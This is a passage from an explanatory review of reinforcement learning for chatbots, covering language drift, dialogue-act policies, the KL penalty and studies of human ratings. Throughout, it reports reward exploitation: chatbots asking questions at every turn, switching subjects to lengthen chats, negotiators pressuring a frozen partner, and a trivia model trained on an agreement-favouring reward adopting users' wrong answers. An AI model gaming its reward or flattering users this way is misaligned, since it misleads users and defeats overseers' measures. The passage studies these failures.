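The ratings also suggest that the question reward isn't bad in itself, since it produced both the lowest-rated and the highest-rated of the ten chatbots. In its sample conversation, the VHRL version varies its wording when it asks about hobbies and music, and it asks no question in one turn. It is therefore fair to call a question exploitation if it replaces an answer or recurs regardless of what the user says, but not if it follows an answer and fits it.

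### Language drift

All the exploits of 2016 were in readable English. But agents that first learn from human text can slowly lose its grammar and meanings when they then train by talking to each other and are rewarded only for success at a task. Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) call this language drift in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*.

Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017), in *Deal or No Deal?*, trained two chatbots to negotiate over a few books, hats and balls, which were worth different amounts to each. The agents learned first from 5,808 human negotiations, then by REINFORCE, with the points they won as the reward. When both agents kept learning, they diverged from human language. The researchers therefore froze one agent and added a step of supervised training after every four steps of reinforcement learning. Even so, after reinforcement learning the agent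 predicted human messages slightly less well, and its perplexity (lower is better) rose from 5.47 to 5.86. As the researchers point out, this need not mean its English was worse, because it may have been saying different things.

The agent had also learned to exploit its frozen partner:

| Agent | Points against the frozen agent | Points against people | Negotiations with people that ended in a deal |
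|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 5.4 | 4.7 | 76.5% |
| After reinforcement learning | 7.1 | 4.3 | 67.3% |
| The same, with planning ahead | 8.3 | 4.6 | 57.2% |

Reinforcement learning raised the agent's score by 1.7 points against the frozen agent but lowered its score by 0.4 against people. The trained agents often rephrased the same demand turn after turn, and the frozen agent tended to give in. People often walked away instead, although that left both sides with nothing. The planning version also often opened with "Deal" and then made a counter-offer, which frustrated people. Lewis and colleagues suggest that it had learned from the human data that negotiation usually stops after such words. *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (2024) repeated the experiment with newer language models on a modified version of the game, and self-play again made the conversations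 less diverse.

In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) chose a task where they could check an agent's wording against a correct answer, which a negotiation doesn't have. One agent translated French into English, a second translated that English into German, and the reward was the probability that the second agent assigned to the correct German sentence. Both agents could already translate before the joint training began. During that training, the BLEU score of the German rose from 16.3 to 24.5, while that of the English fell from 27.2 to 12.4. One English sentence about an old man looking at a table ended with "table" six times in a row.

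The agents gained little from this drift. When Lee and colleagues froze the first agent and trained only the second, the German translations still scored 22.4, so three quarters of the improvement required no change to the English.

Words also changed meaning. In one run, the first agent used "punk" in 15 of the 35 sentences that should have contained "child", and the second agent translated it correctly as "Kind". *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (2020) measures the loss of grammar, which it calls structural drift, by the probability a separate language model assigns to a message. That test would catch the six tables but miss "a punk sitting on a rock", which is good English.

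In *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017) trained two agents without any human text. One agent saw an object with a colour, a style and a shape, and the other had to find out two of these properties by exchanging symbols that had no meaning at the start. With 64 symbols each, the agents solved every case they had trained on, but the first agent mostly ignored the questions and sent a code for the whole object. The code worked poorly for new objects, where the agents got both properties right in only 25.6 percent of cases. When Kottur and colleagues cut the first agent's vocabulary to four symbols and the second's to three, and erased the first agent's memory between rounds, the symbols took on consistent meanings and the figure for new objects rose to 74.4 percent.

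Sankar and Ravi cite both the experiment by Kottur and colleagues and the negotiation study as evidence that reinforcement learning makes agents lose language they learned from people. But only the agents in the negotiation study had learned language from people first. The Kottur experiment supports a different point, that reinforcement learning doesn't push agents toward a human-like language if a private code earns the same reward.

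A private code would have earned much less under the 2016 rewards. Half of the coherence reward is the probability that a frozen model of film subtitles assigns to the turn, which would be very low for "table table table". But any sentence with a question word and a question mark earns the full question reward, however strange the rest of it is. Jaques and colleagues call this reward "easily exploitable". One of their chatbots was trained on a mix of rewards without a KL penalty, which lowers the reward when the chatbot's word probabilities move away from the original model's. It produced questions like "where did you say to me?" at every turn.

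## What kept the trained chatbots' language realistic?

Reinforcement learning that works on single words can change any word's probability to raise the reward, and a reward for question marks can be earned even if the question isn't English. Researchers tried two ways to keep the language realistic. One is to let reinforcement learning choose something coarser than words, such as the type of reply, and leave the wording to a model trained on human conversations. The other is the KL penalty, which lets the words change but reduces the reward for every departure from the original model.

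### Choosing the type of reply

Xu, Wu and Wu (2018), in *Towards Explainable and Controllable Open Domain Dialogue Generation with Dialogue Acts*, sorted the turns of a chat into seven types, or dialogue acts. Six are statements, questions and answers that either stay on the current subject or switch to a new one. The seventh covers everything else, such as greetings and thanks. Three native speakers labelled 500 conversations from Baidu Tieba, a Chinese forum. People had changed the subject at least once in 78 percent of them, after 3.4 turns on average. Xu and colleagues concluded that a chatbot needs to change the subject sometimes, whereas Li and colleagues had counted such changes among their chatbot's faults.

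Xu and colleagues' system has two networks. The policy reads the conversation so far and chooses an act. A second network then writes the reply from the last two turns, with the chosen act placed in front of them like an extra word. Both networks learned from 9 million conversations, whose acts a classifier had labelled with 70 percent accuracy. Xu and colleagues then froze the writing network and applied REINFORCE only to the policy, which chose among seven acts rather than 30,000 words and could not damage the grammar of the replies.

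The reward for an act was 0.67 times the expected length of the conversation plus 0.33 times the expected relevance of the replies. To estimate both, the system simulated ten continuations of up to 20 turns. A continuation ended early if a speaker nearly repeated their own last turn, or if three turns in a row were nearly the same. Relevance came from a network trained to tell real replies from random ones. If its score runs from 0 to 1, as is usual for such networks, one extra turn adds about twice as much to the reward as raising relevance from its minimum to its maximum.

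Three judges graded each system's replies to 1,000 test conversations, and five people held 100 chats each with every chatbot in the table.

| System | Senseless or irrelevant | Acceptable | Interesting | Turns in self-play | Turns with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 method, re-implemented | 39.3% | 46.2% | 14.2% | 4.36 | 4.54 |
| Dialogue acts, supervised | 27.9% | 47.5% | 24.4% | 7.36 | 5.24 |
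| Dialogue acts, after reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 38.6% | 27.3% | 7.87 | 5.58 |

Reinforcement learning made the conversations longer but many of the replies worse. The share of senseless replies rose by 6 percentage points, about three standard errors if each reply is counted as one judgment. The share of interesting replies rose by 3 points, about one and a half standard errors.

The extra length came from changing the subject. Before reinforcement learning, 65 percent of the simulated conversations contained a change of subject, and afterwards 94 percent did. Conversations with a change became shorter, from 8.66 turns to 8.18, and so did those without one, from 4.78 to 2.67. The average rose only because many more conversations now included a change of subject, and those were still the longer kind. Changing the subject is an easy way to avoid the repetition that ends a simulated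 conversation, so the policy learned to exploit the length reward using only its seven acts.

Freezing the network that writes the replies also preserves its faults, because the same network writes them after reinforcement learning. In one chat, the supervised version said it was trying to gain weight. When the tester suggested ice cream, the chatbot replied that it had even eaten *A Song of Ice and Fire*, a series of fantasy novels.

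### The ease-of-answering reward without the words

Sankar and Ravi used a similar design with one of the 2016 rewards, ease of answering. Their policy chooses two dialogue acts for the next reply, one from each of two lists of ten. The first list comes from recorded telephone conversations and includes appreciation and yes-no questions. The second comes from conversations about booking holidays and includes offers, requests and apologies. A decoder writes the reply from the conversation and the chosen acts. The encoders that read the conversation are part of the policy, so training on the reward could alter them too. Sankar and Ravi therefore added a penalty that grows with the squared distance between the network's weights and their values after supervised training.

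They also changed the reward in a useful way. Li and colleagues computed the probability of a dull reply from the latest turn alone, whereas Sankar and Ravi computed it from the whole conversation, so "Why?" can score differently in different places. (Their printed formula lacks the minus sign and would reward turns that invite dull replies, but the text describes the reward correctly.)

For 200 messages, three judges compared the replies with those of the same model before reinforcement learning. They found the new reply more diverse or interesting in 55 percent of cases and the old one in 29 percent. On relevance the new replies won by 43 percent to 27. By the approximation used for the 2016 results, these margins are about four and three standard errors. The most common generic replies changed as follows:

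| Reply | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|
| "i dont understand why" | 15.6% | 0% |
| "i dont know how" | 14.0% | 0% |
| "thank you so much" | 7.3% | 7.6% |
| "i would love to see" | 5.7% | 0.7% |
| "i have no idea" | 3.3% | 4.3% |

With three rarer phrases included, the total fell from 56 to 15 percent. "Thank you so much" remained, which is consistent with the reward. The formula scores the likely replies to a turn, whether or not the turn itself is dull, and few people answer thanks with "I don't know". The rise of "i have no idea" may be chance, since it amounts to three replies in a sample of about 300. That sample size is suggested by the published percentages, most of which are close to multiples of a third of a percent.

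Some of the new replies were fluent but irrelevant. For example, when someone complained that nobody had brought them cake, one chatbot replied, "i cant wait to see you in the city."

Sankar and Ravi argued that choosing attributes would keep the language realistic, but they didn't train a second chatbot word by word on the same reward, so their results can't confirm it. Xu and colleagues included a word-level system, the 2016 method, which produced more senseless replies than theirs. But their system was already well ahead before any reinforcement learning, so most of its advantage came from the dialogue acts and the supervised training.

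### Training the hidden vector and the words together

VHRED, the model that Saleh and colleagues started from, learns a finer description of what people do in conversation than a hand-written list of seven or twenty acts. One of its networks summarises the conversation and updates the summary once per utterance. From the summary s, the model computes the mean and spread of a normal distribution and draws a vector z of 600 numbers from it. The decoder then writes the words from s and z. Because z influences the whole utterance, Saleh and colleagues treated it as an action that reinforcement learning could adjust.

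Their method, VHRL, minimises this loss at each turn:

L = −[α R<sup>m</sup> log p(z|s) + β R<sup>w</sup> log π(a|z, s)]

The first term concerns the choice of z, and p(z|s) is the probability density of z given the conversation s. The second term concerns the words, and π(a|z, s) is the probability of the utterance a given z and s. Each R is the sum of the rewards that follow, with later ones discounted, and the weights α and β set how strongly the rewards affect each level. The superscripts stand for "manager" and "worker", the usual names for the two levels. The two sums could contain different rewards, for instance with the repetition reward applied only to the choice of z, but Saleh and colleagues used the same rewards for both.

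The second term is ordinary REINFORCE. The first changes the distribution from which the model draws z. If one number in z has mean 0 and variance 1 and the model draws 0.5, the slope of the log-density with respect to the mean is the distance from the mean divided by the variance, or 0.5. If the rewards add up to 2, α is 1 and the step size is 0.1, the mean moves by 0.1 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.1 towards the value drawn. If the rewards add up to −2, it moves away by the same amount. The reward can therefore change a decision about the whole utterance as well as the probability of each word in it.

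VHRL learned the repetition and similarity rewards better than word-level REINFORCE. The two methods did equally well on sentiment and toxicity, perhaps because these depend more on particular words. VHRL also trains its levels jointly, so word-level adjustments change the network that produces z. Saleh and colleagues tried training the levels in alternation, so that these adjustments no longer reached that network, and people who chatted with both versions rated the joint one higher.

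VHRL is the weakest of these methods at keeping language realistic, because the decoder keeps changing and nothing in the loss keeps it close to human text. Saleh and colleagues relied partly on combining rewards, since a chatbot can't easily exploit several conflicting ones at once. They gave avoiding repetition a weight of 0.5, questions 0.25, positive sentiment 0.15, and similarity and low toxicity 0.05 each. They first rescaled each reward to the same average and spread, so these weights reflect each reward's real influence better than the 2016 weights of Li and colleagues, who did not report rescaling.

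### A price for leaving the original model

The KL penalty measures how far the new policy q has moved from the original model p. It uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average of log q(x) − log p(x) over replies x drawn from q. If the original model gave a word a probability of 1 percent and the new policy gives it 50 percent, each use of the word adds log 50, or about 3.9, to the penalty. If the two models agree everywhere, the penalty is zero.

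In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) brought this penalty to neural networks that write sequences. They objected that in earlier work, including the chatbot of Li and colleagues, reinforcement learning overwrote what the model had learned from data. They mainly tested the penalty on a network trained on 30,000 songs and then rewarded for following textbook rules of melody. With the rewards alone, the network chose notes to which the original model gave a typical probability of 0.026, about the same as if it had picked at random from the 38 options at each step. The versions with the penalty stayed closer to real songs and still learned the most heavily weighted rule, as the share of notes in overlong repetitions fell from 63 percent to almost none.

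The 2016 chatbot reward already contained one of the KL penalty's two terms. Its coherence part included log p(x), the log-probability that a frozen supervised model gives to the turn. The reward lacked the other term, −log q(x), which rewards the policy for keeping its replies varied. Without that term, the best policy gives the single highest-scoring reply every time. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that this collapse would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly.

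With both halves in place, the aim is to find the policy q that maximises:

J(q) = E<sub>q</sub>[r]/c − KL(q‖p)

Here E<sub>q</sub>[r] is the average reward under q, and c sets the price of moving away: the larger it is, the less the reward counts. The best policy has a simple form. Take the original probabilities, multiply each by e<sup>r(x)/c</sup>, and divide by their total Z so that they add up to one:

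p*(x) = p(x) e<sup>r(x)/c</sup> / Z

To prove that this is the optimum, take logarithms and solve for the reward:

r(x)/c = log p*(x) − log p(x) + log Z

Putting this into the objective makes log p(x) cancel:

J(q) = Σ q(x) [log p*(x) − log p(x) + log Z − log q(x) + log p(x)] = log Z − KL(q‖p*)

A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Since Z doesn't depend on q, the objective is highest when q equals p*. Korbak and colleagues interpret this result as Bayes' rule, with the original model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. The formula holds for rewards from any source. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) applies it to rewards based on human preferences and on checks of correctness.

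Suppose that the original model asks a question 20 percent of the time, and that a question earns 1 and anything else earns 0. The best policy then depends on c:

| c | Factor for questions, e<sup>1/c</sup> | Probability of a question |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 1 | 20% |
| 2 | 1.65 | 29% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 7.39 | 65% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 99.98% |

At c = 1, a policy that always asks gets the full reward of 1 but incurs a penalty of log 5, or 1.61, for a total of −0.61. The unchanged model gets 0.20. The highest possible total comes from asking about 40 percent of the time, which gives 0.40 − 0.105 = 0.295. At c = 0.1, the reward counts ten times as much, so the penalty hardly matters.

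The penalty also prevents one good reply from crowding out another. In the earlier example with three possible replies, two questions earned equal rewards and started at 30 and 10 percent. Plain policy gradient training drove the rarer one towards zero. With the penalty, the best policy keeps them at three to one, because the formula multiplies both probabilities by the same factor. They rise to 48 and 16 percent at c = 1, and even at c = 0.1 they settle at 75 and 25 percent.

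### The penalty in live chats

In 2019, Jaques and colleagues tested the penalty on chatbots, which they trained on 14,232 exchanges between real people and more than 40 earlier chatbots. The reward had seven parts with nearly equal weights. Five measured users' reactions: positive sentiment, improving sentiment, laughter (how often a user typed "ha"), the number of words typed and the length of the conversation. The sixth favoured replies close in meaning to the user's message, and the seventh gave 0.5 for a question word and 0.5 for a question mark.

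Jaques and colleagues used a form of Q-learning because it can learn from recorded conversations that another system produced. Li and colleagues had rejected Q-learning, arguing that a model's probabilities are a poor starting point for predicting rewards. The KL penalty removes much of this difficulty. In one version, called Ψ-learning, the network learns to predict the reward divided by c, plus the original log-probability of the word, plus a term for the future. When the rewards are all zero, this sum equals the original log-probability, so the supervised model already makes the right predictions and training only has to add the effect of the reward.

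Batch Q, the version without the penalty, asked a question at every turn and filled the 30-word limit. When greeted with "hey, what's up?", it began its reply with "where did you get??, that sounds so exciting", and it began with the same words two turns later. A chatbot trained with the penalty conversed oddly, but in sentences a person might write. Given the same greeting, it said it was glad to see the user and happy that they were not alone. It then apologised for no reason, and when the user told it not to, it answered, "that's really nice to me".

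For the ratings, 90 crowdworkers chatted with the systems for at least three turns and gave 718 sets of scores from 1 to 7.

| Training | Quality | Fluency | Diversity | Relatedness | Empathy | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch Q, no penalty | 1.87 | 2.36 | 2.20 | 1.91 | 2.58 | 10.92 |
| Q-learning with the penalty | 2.38 | 3.24 | 3.42 | 2.38 | 2.56 | 13.98 |
| Ψ-learning with the penalty | 2.33 | 3.73 | 2.82 | 2.31 | 3.47 | 14.66 |

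(The paper prints a total of 11.91 for Batch Q, but its five ratings add up to 10.92.) The sums have margins of about ±1.6 to ±1.8, and the advantage of the penalised chatbots was statistically significant. The penalty prevented most of the damage that training on this reward would have done, but the penalised chatbots' quality scores were still low, at about 2.4 out of 7. They drew more of the rewarded reactions from users than the original model, which had gone through no reinforcement learning, but did no better on quality.

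Exploitation of the reward may not explain everything that went wrong with Batch Q. Its questions look like exploitation, since they earn a reward directly, but its rambling is harder to explain that way because no part of the reward counts the words in the chatbot's own turn. Errors in estimating the value of replies may also have contributed. A system that learns from recordings can't try out new replies, so it has to estimate the value of those that never occur in the data. Some estimates are far too high, and Q-learning selects the replies with the highest estimates. The penalty helps here too, because strange replies are improbable under the original model.

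The change in tone came from the reward. Jaques and colleagues noticed that the chatbots had become polite, supportive and cheerful, presumably because users had reacted well to such language. They then listed typical phrases and counted them. Because they chose the phrases after seeing the change, the counts illustrate it but are not an independent test of it.

They also trained eight chatbots with the penalty, each on a single reward. The one rewarded for questions had the highest fluency score of the eight, 4.31, and the second-highest total, 14.71. According to the paper's appendix, it still exploited its reward easily, but in readable English. The totals ranged from 12.43 for similarity to 15.40 for positive sentiment. That gap is about as wide as the one between Batch Q and the penalised versions, so choosing a good reward mattered about as much as having the penalty.

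### What the penalty leaves uncorrected

The penalty limits how far a wrong reward can move the chatbot, but it does not correct the reward, which appears unchanged in the formula for the best policy. *GARDO* (2025), on models that generate images, illustrates this with two outputs that are equally probable under the original model. The reward alone then determines which becomes more frequent, so if the worse output has the higher reward, the trained model will produce it more often than the better one.

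The penalty gives less protection when the reward can get larger. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the penalty has weight c, no reply can become more than e<sup>1/c</sup> times as probable as before, which is 2.7 times at c = 1. The information-flow reward of 2016 has no upper limit. Two turns might be equally probable under the original model but have cosines of 0.5 and 0.001 to the speaker's previous turn. At its weight of 0.25, the reward would make the second, unrelated turn 4.7 times as probable as the first if c = 1, and 500 times as probable if c = 0.25.

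Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that a KL penalty can fail when the errors in a reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls slower than exponentially as its size grows. A policy can then earn arbitrarily high reward while staying arbitrarily close to the original model, and be no more useful than that model. For example, a faulty reward might give a score of a billion to a worthless reply that the original model produces once in a million times. Raising that reply's frequency to one in a thousand would add about a million to the average reward and only 0.006 to the KL divergence. If the errors are light-tailed and unrelated to real quality, the penalty does lead to good outcomes. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined appeared to be light-tailed, though they doubted that errors in practice are unrelated to quality.

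Staying close to the original model also has a drawback when the original is dull. In the invented example from 2015, "I don't know" had a probability of 10 percent after "How old are you?" and "Twenty-five" had 3 percent. For the best policy to favor the age, its reward must exceed that of "I don't know" by more than c × log(10/3), or about 1.2c. At c = 2, the value Jaques and colleagues used for their chatbots, the gap is 2.4, more than twice the maximum their question reward could give a question. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes more generally that the penalty is the most common way to keep a reward accurate during training, but limits how much the policy can learn.

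The KL penalty is also small for an exploit to which the original model already assigns a high probability. In a second experiment in *Sequence Tutor*, a network wrote the formulas of molecules and earned rewards for valid, drug-like ones that are easy to make. The researchers saw that it could exploit the reward by writing a single nitrogen atom or a long chain of carbon, so they added deductions for both. Even with these deductions and the KL penalty, the finished system favoured simple molecules rich in carbon, partly because carbon was so common in its training data. The share of valid molecules rose from 30 to 36 percent, but their average score for drug-likeness fell from 0.68 to 0.42.

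Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, measured the effect of a wrong reward when the penalty worked perfectly. A current language model answered trivia questions after the user had stated a wrong answer as their belief. It could give only the correct answer or the user's, and initially chose the user's 3.1 percent of the time. A second copy of the same model, instructed to favour agreement, supplied the reward. With only two possible answers, the researchers could compute the best policy directly from the formula, so training flaws could not distort the result. At a strength equivalent to c = 0.25, wrong answers rose to 37.7 percent.

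They then corrected the reward by replacing the second copy's score with the truth for every answer they had labelled. When they labelled 256 answers from the model's ordinary output, almost all were correct, and the error stayed above 33 percent. When they drew the 256 so that about half were wrong, the error fell to 2.1 percent.

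## Did people who chatted with these systems rate them higher?

People who chatted with these systems usually rated the trained chatbot no higher than the supervised model it started from, and in two comparisons they rated it clearly lower. The researchers who tested the 2016 rewards live with three judges left out the supervised model, so that test doesn't allow this comparison. The evidence comes from tests of later rewards, mostly by one group at the MIT Media Lab, which recruited crowdworkers to chat with its systems online.

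### A gap of 0.22 points

After testing their five rewards separately, Saleh and colleagues trained chatbots on a weighted mix of all five. Crowdworkers chatted with these chatbots, with VHRED (the supervised starting point) and with a small Transformer, the type of network behind current language models. They rated each system from 1 to 7 on the same four scales as in the single-reward study.

| System | Quality | Fluency | Diversity | Contingency | Total | Chat length |
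|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VHRL | 2.91 | 4.65 | 4.26 | 2.67 | 14.49 | 12.84 |
| VHRED, supervised | 2.84 | 4.53 | 4.43 | 2.47 | 14.27 | 10.94 |
| Word-level REINFORCE | 2.89 | 4.47 | 3.67 | 2.80 | 13.84 | 11.60 |
| Transformer, supervised | 2.62 | 4.17 | 3.23 | 2.34 | 12.36 | 11.28 |
| VHRL, levels trained in alternation | 2.46 | 4.15 | 3.61 | 2.02 | 12.24 | 12.14 |
| Ψ-learning on recorded chats | 2.17 | 3.89 | 3.13 | 1.98 | 11.17 | 11.44 |

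VHRL's total is 0.22 points above VHRED's, on a scale from 4 to 28. Saleh and colleagues conclude that VHRL was the only method to improve on VHRED, but they published no error bars. A study the group published in 2020 gives a rough idea of the noise. In it, 40 raters each gave the supervised model five ratings, and the total of the five had a 95 percent margin of ±1.93. A total of four ratings would have a margin of about ±1.5, and the difference between two chatbots' totals would have a margin of about ±2.2, ten times the gap between VHRL and VHRED. Margins shrink with the square root of the number of raters, so reducing this one to 0.22 would take about 4,000 raters per chatbot. Comparing the scores each worker gave to different chatbots might require fewer, but Saleh and colleagues don't report such a comparison.

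The group also tested VHRED models trained on the same Reddit forum in two other studies. Across the three studies, the VHRED totals on these four questions were 14.4, 14.3 and 13.0, a range of 1.4 points. Chat length may explain part of this range, because the study with the lowest total required at least six turns, while the others required at least three.

So the result does not show that VHRL made the chatbot better. It does suggest that the training did no great harm, which is useful to a developer who wants less toxic language and doesn't need higher ratings.

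The overall 0.43-point deficit of word-level REINFORCE is also too small to interpret, but it includes a 0.76-point drop in diversity, which a gain in contingency partly offset. VHRL's diversity rating also fell slightly. Diversity is the rating one would most expect to rise, because avoiding repetition had half the weight in the reward.

Saleh and colleagues also count VHRL's longer chats in its favour, but chat length and total rating correlate at only 0.23 across these six systems.

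### More laughter, lower ratings

In *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*, Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020) checked their rewards against chatbot users' opinions before training, which Li and colleagues had not done in 2016. They put more than 40 supervised chatbots online, with buttons for voting each reply up or down, and collected 46,061 exchanges. They then compared upvoted and downvoted replies on 30 candidate measures.

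Jaques and colleagues built their reward from eight measures that were higher in the replies users upvoted: positive sentiment and laughter from the user, questions and positive sentiment from the chatbot, two kinds of similarity between their messages, and two kinds of avoiding repetition. Each had a weight of 0.10 or 0.15. They left out conversation length and specificity because neither was higher in upvoted replies, although the group's 2019 reward had included length.

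They trained chatbots on the recorded exchanges using Q-learning, with and without the KL penalty. Then 80 new crowdworkers chatted with the chatbots and rated them on five qualities, giving 40 sets of ratings for each chatbot. The last two columns of the table show distances from the average in standard deviations. "Users' reactions" refers to their positive sentiment and laughter.

| System | Diversity | Total | Net upvotes | Users' reactions |
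|---|---|---|---|---|
| VHRED, supervised | 4.05 | 16.03 ± 1.93 | 0.27 | −0.04 |
| Q-learning with the penalty | 2.65 | 12.18 ± 1.59 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Ψ-learning with the penalty | 2.30 | 11.30 ± 1.63 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Batch Q, no penalty | 1.15 | 8.70 ± 0.97 | −0.16 | 0.01 |

The best trained chatbot scored 3.85 points below the supervised model, a gap of about three standard errors. Diversity accounts for more than a third of that gap. The penalty again made a large difference, since Batch Q, which lacked it, did far worse, but it did not bring the trained chatbots back to the level they started from.

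The systems rank differently in the last two columns. Users gave the supervised model the most net upvotes, but wrote less cheerful messages to it than to either penalised chatbot. Even Batch Q, which users rated worst, drew slightly more of the rewarded reactions than the supervised model did.

The training made users friendlier, which the reward encouraged, but it did not make them like the chatbot more. A published chat suggests why. A user typed a greeting, the chatbot wished them a great day, and the user thanked it and called this very sweet. A program that measures sentiment will score a polite thank-you as positive, whether or not the user is enjoying the conversation.

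The group found the same pattern with the penalised chatbots from the 2019 live chats. These chatbots had started from a stronger supervised model, which had extra training to track sentiment and meaning. That model scored 18.59, about 3.9 points more than the better of the two chatbots, again a difference of about three standard errors.

Jaques and colleagues also trained eight chatbots on one signal each, using Ψ-learning with the penalty:

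| Signal used as the reward | Diversity | Total | Users' reactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding repetition | 2.95 | 15.48 | 0.05 |
| Sharing words with the user's message | 2.98 | 14.60 | −0.18 |
| Users' votes | 2.88 | 14.53 | −0.07 |
| Positive sentiment from the user | 2.90 | 14.40 | 0.05 |
| Laughter from the user | 3.05 | 14.28 | 0.01 |
| Asking questions | 2.63 | 14.05 | 0.09 |
| Similar meaning to the user's message | 2.38 | 12.85 | −0.11 |
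| Positive sentiment from the chatbot | 1.88 | 12.05 | 0.14 |

The chatbot trained against repetition came closest to the supervised model. The gap of 0.55 is less than half a standard error, so the two may be equally good, but this is the best of eight results and is probably partly due to luck. The eight average 14.03, which is two points, or about 1.9 standard errors, below the supervised model. Different people may also have rated the two sets of chatbots, which makes the comparison less direct. Each worker rated seven or eight chatbots, and 40 workers rating seven plus 40 rating eight gives exactly the reported 600 sets of ratings.

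The chatbot rewarded for its own cheerfulness had the lowest total rating of the eight chatbots, but it drew the most sentiment and laughter from users. More surprisingly, the chatbot trained to avoid repetition had a diversity rating of 2.95, more than a point (nearly three standard errors) below the model it started from.

Diversity fell under all eight rewards, so the training method is a more likely cause than any single reward. Jaques and colleagues suspect that they had too little data and that the chatbots therefore learned to stay within the narrow range of conversations that had earned high rewards. If so, the low ratings are partly due to learning from 45,000 recorded exchanges and not only to the rewards. However, the selection procedure should have helped the trained chatbots, because the researchers chatted with several saved versions from each training run and kept the one they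 liked best. They conclude that their rewards were insufficient to raise ratings, at least with the data they had.

### Choosing a level instead of a maximum

See and colleagues did raise ratings without using reinforcement learning. Their chatbot had a short persona, with facts such as being left-handed, and held six-turn chats with crowdworkers who had personas of their own. More than 100 people rated each of 28 versions for engagingness (how much they enjoyed the chat, from 1 to 4) and for seven other qualities. The researchers then adjusted the averages to account for some people giving higher ratings than others.

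To reduce repetition while the chatbot was writing, they subtracted 3.5 from the log-probability of any word that would complete a word pair from one of its earlier turns, which divides the word's probability by about 33. They also banned content words that the chatbot had already used. This cut the share of repeated word pairs from 47 percent to less than 1 percent, compared with about 5 percent in human conversations.

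To control how often the chatbot asked questions, the researchers sorted the training examples into eleven groups, in which 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 100 percent of the replies contained a question mark. The network received the group number as an extra input and learned to ask questions at the corresponding rate. In a chat, the researchers could set the number, and the network determined which replies contained questions.

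Every version in the table except the first includes repetition control.

| Version | Turns with a question | Engagingness | Humanness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary beam search | 81% | 2.29 | 1.71 |
| Repetition control | 50% | 2.82 | 2.40 |
| Stricter repetition control | 45% | 2.97 | 2.62 |
| Questions set to level 7 of 10 | 66% | 2.99 | 2.35 |
| Questions at nearly every turn | 99.5% | 2.74 | 2.19 |
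| Rare words favoured, weight 4 | 46% | 2.96 | 2.44 |
| Rare words favoured, weight 8 | 27% | 2.39 | 1.80 |
| Human partner | 29% | 3.04 | 3.35 |

Repetition control accounts for three quarters of the gain between ordinary beam search and the best version. Each score has an uncertainty of about 0.11, so the improvement of 0.53 from repetition control is more than three standard errors of the difference, but the further 0.17 from asking more questions is only about one. A stricter form of repetition control, which also blocked word pairs from the partner's messages and repeated word pairs within a turn, scored 2.97 without extra questions or rarer words, which weakens the case for both. See and colleagues discovered this after building the other versions.

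People rated the best versions nearly as engaging as human partners but much less human, so they could enjoy chatting with something they recognised as a program.

Putting too much weight on a useful quality can make a chatbot less engaging. With a weight of 4 on rare words, the chatbot used them about as often as people do. At a weight of 8, it used far rarer words than people do, and its engagingness fell almost to the level of ordinary beam search. Engagingness also peaked when about 66 percent of turns contained a question, though this peak was less pronounced. The aims can also conflict. The setting meant to produce a question every turn reached only 80 percent at first, because repetition control penalised pairs such as "do you" and "what is", which many questions need.

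Crowdworkers rated the chatbot slightly lower for listening when it had a moderate bonus for words related to the partner's message than when it didn't (3.13 against 3.21), and its engagingness fell from 2.97 to 2.83. The researchers had expected the bonus to help, because the chatbot ignored the partner less often in the 100 examples they looked at. Ratings may have fallen because the bonus led to rarer words and more sentences that didn't quite make sense.

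Rare words appealed more to people who read the conversations than to people who took part in them. When readers compared two conversations and picked the more interesting speaker, they chose the version that favored rare words with a weight of 6 over the version with only repetition control 84 percent of the time. People who had chatted with these two versions gave them almost the same score for interestingness, 2.93 and 2.84. See and colleagues suspect that some participants rated the task, which can hold only limited interest, instead of the chatbot.

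Reinforcement learning with a simple reward for asking questions would not stop at a question rate of 66 percent. If a KL penalty is added, its strength determines where the rate settles, not people's preferences. Researchers would have to try several strengths and ask people to rate the results, which is how See and colleagues found their levels.

Even so, this is not a controlled comparison of the two approaches. See and colleagues' starting model repeated itself so much that it had plenty of room to improve, whereas VHRED's responses were already fairly varied. See and colleagues also selected their best settings from 28, which makes those settings look slightly better than they are.

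### A good predictor can be a poor target

Ghandeharioun and colleagues fitted a self-play score to people's ratings. Across 12 chatbots, the score's correlation with live ratings of quality was above 0.7, compared with below 0.5 for older automatic measures. This might make it seem well suited to designing rewards.

With only 12 chatbots, a correlation of 0.7 could reflect a true value anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.9. Six of the chatbots had learned from film dialogue and six from Reddit, and people rated the Reddit group higher on average. Labeling each chatbot only by its training data, 1 for Reddit and 0 for film, gives a correlation of 0.83 with the published quality ratings. The score may do more than tell the two groups apart, but a correlation above 0.7 doesn't prove that it does.

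This also shows how a measure can predict ratings and still be useless as a reward. People preferred the chatbots trained on Reddit, so if those chatbots use a certain phrase more often, the phrase will predict higher ratings. Training a film chatbot to use the phrase won't make it better, because the phrase isn't why people preferred the Reddit chatbots.

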